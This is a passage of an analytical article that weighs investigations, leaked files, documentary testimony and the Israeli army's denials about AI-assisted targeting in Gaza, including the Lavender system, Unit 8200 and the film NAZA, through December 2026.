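The best-known example of the language problem is *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, which Hamas operatives often used as code for a bomb. The system could not distinguish a coded conversation from one about fruit. "Do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" one person asked. The Jerusalem Post presented this in its summary as a finding of the audit, but Dwoskin gave it separately, as an example of how the volume of intercepts could overwhelm analysts.

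Three people told the Post that under Sariel and other intelligence leaders, the unit had cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. One of them said that 60 percent of its employees had engineering or technology jobs by 7 October 2023, twice the share of a decade earlier. Sariel had predicted in his book that technology could replace 80 percent of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. Two former senior commanders considered the focus on AI a significant reason Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October. They said the unit had lost its "culture of warning", in which even junior analysts could take their concerns straight to the top.

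A former Unit 8200 official had already made a similar charge, suggesting, as Lawfare relayed, that the unit had strayed from analysis into developing technology and feeding the joint pool. In February 2025 the army's partial findings on the attack included overreliance on technological surveillance, according to the Center for Israel Education. But technological surveillance covers much more than AI, and the findings also listed other causes, such as underestimating Hamas's intentions and capabilities.

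The Post's most striking example also only partly supports the charge. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plan for breaking into Israel but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. A human analyst had done her job, so the failure was that her commanders did not hear her. Sariel, who had announced in September 2024 that he would step down, declined to comment to the Post. In Ynet's *October 7 was not an accident*, he admitted he had failed and asked for forgiveness, but blamed "a disease that spread through the military".

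The dispute over the attack has little bearing on Abraham's claims, since a unit can miss a warning and still choose its targets carefully. The army called the claim that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark". It told the Post that better tools for compiling information make the process more accurate and had, if anything, reduced civilian harm. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom the army had briefed on its AI in 2021, argued that finding enemy capabilities faster would shorten a war and so reduce casualties.

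This may be true of some individual strikes. Fewer people are endangered if an algorithm finds a rocket buried in a field than if the army misses it and strikes a house instead. But total harm also depends on the number of strikes. If software halves the average harm per strike but triples the number of strikes, total harm rises by half. Tal Mimran, the former army legal adviser, thinks Western armies must adopt AI. He called it a game-changer for pace, but he does not think it is one for quality.

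After 7 October, Unit 8200 increased its efforts to recruit Arabic-speaking analysts. According to Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, a summary of the Post investigation, some of them had the job of evaluating and criticizing the AI systems.

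## New witnesses, leaked files and the army's detailed denial, 2025 to December 2026

*Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), the first large investigation of 2025, also covered poor machine handling of Arabic. The Associated Press report drew on internal documents, company data and interviews with current and former Israeli officials. It found that the army's use of AI from the two American companies was nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than just before the attack of 7 October 2023. That figure is less informative than it sounds, because the starting level may have been tiny and the figure measures computing, not strikes.

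An Israeli intelligence officer said the army used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and audio messages, which it could then cross-check with its own targeting systems. For example, Azure could find people giving each other directions, and the army's systems could help work out where they were.

Officers also said that a person's profile showed when he had called and whom, but that hearing the original audio or reading a translated transcript took an extra step. The army said that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check the translations, but one intelligence officer described seeing targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations into Hebrew.

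This supports Abraham's claim that officers' checks could be weak, and adds a reason he hadn't given. If the software misreads a conversation and the officer checks its suggestion against the same translation, he will probably confirm the mistake, however long he spends on it. But the investigation doesn't establish how often this happened, and it doesn't test the 10 percent error rate, which was about Lavender's markings. There was hardly any dispute left about the speed of target production. The army told Mednick and colleagues that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy".

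In April 2025 the New York Times reported on AI tools the army had tried out in Gaza. One tool used the sound of a call to estimate the caller's location. Unit 8200 used it to look for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, and got an approximate location. The army then struck Jabalia on 31 October 2023, killing Biari and, by Airwars' count, at least 126 civilians. That toll is consistent with Abraham's claim that the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander, but it doesn't show how many deaths the army expected when it approved the strikes. The Times also described Lavender as an algorithm trained on confirmed Hamas members to predict who else belonged to the group. This brought its account considerably closer to Abraham's, because in December 2024 it had described only a database.

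### A list of named militants

In August 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on a database kept by the army's Military Intelligence Directorate. It named more than 47,000 people the directorate considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and in May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. The army confirmed that the database exists but disputed the figures, according to Common Dreams. The same three outlets published the Lavender story, so this was not independent corroboration. But the new evidence was a file, which doesn't depend on an officer's memory as the earlier testimony did.

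The outlets compared the 8,900 with the roughly 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. That makes 17 percent of the dead identified militants, and the outlets treated the other 83 percent as civilians. The Algemeiner's *ITV's 'Breaking Ranks'*, a hostile review of a different documentary, wrongly describes the 83 percent as women and children, though the figure includes men, and objects to the subtraction. The objection has some merit, because the army will have killed fighters whom it never identified or never listed. But even if the army had killed twice as many militants as it had identified, civilians would still be about 66 percent of the dead.

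The May 2025 list makes a number as large as the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked much easier to believe, since the army evidently kept files on tens of thousands of named individuals. But it doesn't show that software put those people on the list. Analysts could have compiled it by hand over many years, or from documents captured during the war. The list also doesn't establish how many people Lavender had marked in October 2023, or at what threshold.

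The database also complicates two of Abraham's other claims. Nineteen months into the war, about four in five of the people listed were still alive as far as the army knew, so an entry did not lead automatically to a strike. The army also recorded which militants had died, so it must sometimes have found out whom it killed. But Abraham's sources had said only that it seldom checked after strikes on junior operatives, and it could have learned of many deaths later, from intercepted calls or funeral notices. The count of militants also does not show whether anyone counted the civilians who died with them.

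### Twenty-four witnesses

Abraham returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a documentary he directed with Rachel Szor. The title is the army's Hebrew shorthand for a collateral damage estimate, the number of civilians planners expect a strike to harm. La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026), the festival's entry for the film, gives its length as 80 minutes and lists the Guardian as one of two producers. The film premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026 and won the Special Jury Prize. The Guardian made it free to watch online on 7 December.

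Abraham and Szor (2026) wrote in *‘NAZA’*, an article for +972, that they had interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, on the rooftops of Tel Aviv over three years. One described hundreds of cases in which he could hear a family going about its life, with a television on or a baby crying, before he gave clearance to bomb the house. Another spoke of "mass killing on an industrial scale", Balmer (2026) reported for Reuters in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*. The film also contains a claim that commanders approved one strike they expected to kill about 500 civilians, which goes far beyond anything in Abraham's 2024 articles.

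Twenty-four witnesses are stronger evidence than the six behind the Lavender story. If several people from different units describe the same practice, it is less likely to have been the habit of one operations room. But they are not independent corroboration, because Abraham again helped find the witnesses, question them and choose what to use. He and Szor also wrote that some of the testimony had already appeared in his investigative reports, so some of the original six may be among the 24. At least 18 were not sources for the Lavender story, but they may have appeared in his other articles, and not all of them will have worked with Lavender.

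The Guardian says it checked the testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026). The Guardian produced the film, so this check was not independent. The documents could be the best evidence because they would not depend on anyone's memory, but their value depends on which claims they cover. For example, a document recording a limit of 20 would not support the claim about 500.

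The army complained that the filmmakers had not put their allegations to it before publication and had refused it a copy afterwards, so it had to rely on press coverage and a representative who attended a public screening. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reported that the army also said the film cites no directives or records from the time, and gives no specific targets, dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. A date and a place might have identified the witness, but without them no other newsroom can look for the strike that was supposed to kill 500 people.

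### The seven points

The army's first reply, on 11 September, was short. Its fullest came on 1 October, and Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quoted its seven points, which amount to the following:

1. Binding directives distinguish militants from civilians and prohibit deliberate strikes on civilians.
2. The army never planned, approved or carried out a strike expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number".
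3. AI has never independently selected targets.
4. Binding directives never gave automatic authorization to put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander.
5. Lavender is a database that assists analysts, not a database of targets approved for attack.
6. Binding directives do not let officers treat an evacuation warning as permission to disregard the civilians who remain.
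7. The army assesses the results of its strikes, and these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

As in April 2024, the army was partly describing its directives, which may be sound even if officers did not always follow them.

**AI and the choice of targets.** Neither newspaper's December 2024 investigation found that software chose targets without a human, and the central claim of Abraham's Lavender story was that officers approved its choices too readily. The army's denial that AI "independently" chooses targets could be true even if that claim is correct, since an officer who accepts a name because it is in Lavender has formally selected the target himself.

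The army's longer explanation of its software, which the IDF updated on 19 October 2026, goes further and says that an entry in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for identifying someone as a target. Three officers had told the Times that in some units it was. In a detailed reply to the newspaper, the IDF (2025) said that such cases would breach its protocols and that it was "currently unaware" of any. It suggested that the officers might not have known about later oversight, and objected that it could not assess anonymous sources. That objection is fair, but being unaware of such cases is much weaker than having investigated and found none.

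**Lavender as a database.** Like the army's earlier descriptions of Lavender, this one does not rule out that the database includes scores. But the army's wording has become more careful. The seven points neither repeat nor withdraw its April 2024 denial that it used AI to predict who is a terrorist.

On the figure of 20 civilians, the army's argument is stronger than the film's, since a ceiling of 20 is not automatic approval. In its reply to the Times, the IDF also objected to the impression of a "sweeping authority" to endanger 20 civilians in each strike. But it confirmed that its regulations set thresholds of expected civilian harm above which a more senior officer must decide, and that it may move authority between levels of command. The two accounts are therefore fairly close. The army has not said what the thresholds were, and it has not specifically denied that one of them was 20.

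In September 2026 a military official suggested that the witness in *NAZA* had confused such a threshold with permission to kill that many people, according to i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The official may well be right about that, but also disputed that there were set numbers for junior operatives and senior commanders. This second claim is harder to reconcile with The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, an article sympathetic to the army. The article cites the newspaper's earlier reporting that when the army sets a formula for how many civilian deaths per Hamas official are acceptable, it never intends the formula to lead to automatic approval. This supports the army on automatic approval, but it also suggests that the numbers depended on the target, as Abraham's sources had said.

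The Times reported a limit of 500 civilians for all strikes in a day, so its report does not support the film's claim about 500 in one strike. The army adds that nobody has seriously alleged that one of its strikes killed 500 people. This doesn't disprove the claim, since an estimate can be far too high or planners can call a strike off. But the claim rests on one anonymous witness and is the weakest of the film's major allegations.

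The Times reported strikes on Hamas leaders that each endangered more than 100 civilians. The IDF denied authorizing any such attack if it "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander", but acknowledged attacking high-ranking figures who were operating with other militants from essential military infrastructure, despite the possibility of multiple casualties. Both accounts could be accurate. If a commander were in a tunnel under an apartment block with ten of his men, and planners expected 120 civilian deaths, the Times could count this as a strike on a Hamas leader and the army could say that he was not its only objective. The army's denial does conflict with the account of one of Abraham's sources, who said that it authorized about 300 deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, unless Nofal was not the only objective either.

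**Civilians who stayed behind.** Even if the army forbids officers to ignore people who remain after a warning, estimates based on phone use could leave officers unaware of them. The army did not deny "an occasional reliance on the general evacuation rate" of a neighborhood, though it called the critics' picture partial and flawed. It said its methods had "high accuracy rates" but gave no figures. It also conceded that some of the better measures had not been feasible in certain phases of the war. This is the closest the army has come to confirming Abraham's claim about crude estimates.

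The army has now described tens of thousands of targeting missions and reviews of hundreds of incidents. Even 900 incidents out of 20,000 missions would be fewer than one in twenty, and some of the incidents may not have been air strikes. These figures are therefore consistent with the account of the 11 officers who told the Times that the army rarely counted the civilians it killed. But the official who spoke to i24NEWS described a review by a separate unit after the strike as a regular stage of every strike, which contradicts the Times's finding that the army often held no review.

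### How much an intelligence officer sees

The critics' best argument is that the film's witnesses may not have known how the strikes were finally carried out. The official described seven stages: intelligence analysis, verification by a separate intelligence officer, operational planning, legal review, the commander's decision, a last check before the strike and a review after it. He said the witnesses had all worked in the first. An analyst there might produce a high estimate of civilian deaths, hear later that the army had struck the target and assume the estimate still stood. In the meantime, planners might have chosen a smaller bomb, narrowed the target or waited until people had left.

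*NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (Zlochin, 2026) made the same case at greater length. Zlochin objected to Abraham's statement, in an interview about the film, that officers who hear babies crying "still order another strike". He wrote that intelligence officers do not order strikes, and that around 100 military lawyers were in place to review strikes within hours of the October attack. He cited Yair Miron, a reserve lieutenant colonel who published a rebuttal based on his experience of wartime discussions about strikes. He also cited Sarit Zehavi, who helped to develop the army's method of estimating civilian harm and said its purpose was to reduce casualties by changing the weapon, warning residents or canceling the attack.

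Abraham's own reporting helps the critics here. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, an article by the news agency The Media Line, noted that a source in his 2024 Lavender story had called bombing "subject to an examination of collateral damage". An army that makes this examination is not bombing every house in which the software places a suspect. The law also requires commanders to consider the expected harm, so an estimate of civilian deaths does not show that they wanted civilians to die. *NAZA*'s directors conclude that the mass killing was premeditated and intentional. That conclusion needs much more than evidence that the army knew roughly how many people a strike would kill.

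The argument is much weaker against the claims about Lavender. Turning a name in a database into a proposed target is intelligence work, so intelligence officers are the right people to ask how carefully they did it. Later stages might not catch their mistakes. If the software wrongly marked a man who lives alone, the collateral damage estimate would be zero, because it covers only the people around the target, who is presumed to be a militant. The legal adviser and the commander would then see a strike with no expected civilian deaths. Only the intelligence verification is well placed to catch the error, and by several accounts some units cut that step short.

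The objection also doesn't apply to the Times investigation of December 2024, whose sources included people who had helped to approve and carry out strikes. The army has also been inconsistent about what it knows about the film's witnesses. On 11 September the IDF said it was impossible to verify even whether they had served in the army. Less than two weeks later, the official was sure that all of them had worked in the first stage. By 1 October the army said only that they "usually" described early stages.

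The Guardian rejected the army's claim that the film's witnesses were low-ranking and had worked only on the first steps toward a strike. It said that the group came from operations as well as intelligence, and that it included people who had a part in giving strikes their final approval. Zlochin replied that the newspaper's own coverage had repeatedly called them intelligence officers, and that the directors say most of them were. Since a few may not have been, the Guardian's answer may be true, but the film's largest claims may still be poorly supported. That depends largely on whether the witness who described the strike that was expected to kill 500 people helped approve it or only heard about it.

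Few witnesses are likely to come forward by name to settle this. Benjamin Netanyahu, who was prime minister when the war began, has called for a comprehensive investigation of the film's participants, according to an i24NEWS headline. The army said that soldiers who witness a violation of the law must report it, and that this applies to the people in the film. A witness who came forward could therefore face questions about what he revealed and why he had not reported it sooner.

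The army could settle some of the dispute by publishing more data. i24NEWS noted that, as of 7 December 2026, the army had not published how many civilians and combatants died in the disputed strikes, or how often officers overrode recommendations from AI tools. The casualty figures would show how the actual deaths compared with what planners had expected. The override rate would be harder to interpret, because a rate near zero could mean either that the software was very accurate or that officers approved whatever it suggested. Readers could tell which only if the army also published how often later checks found that an approved target was not a militant.
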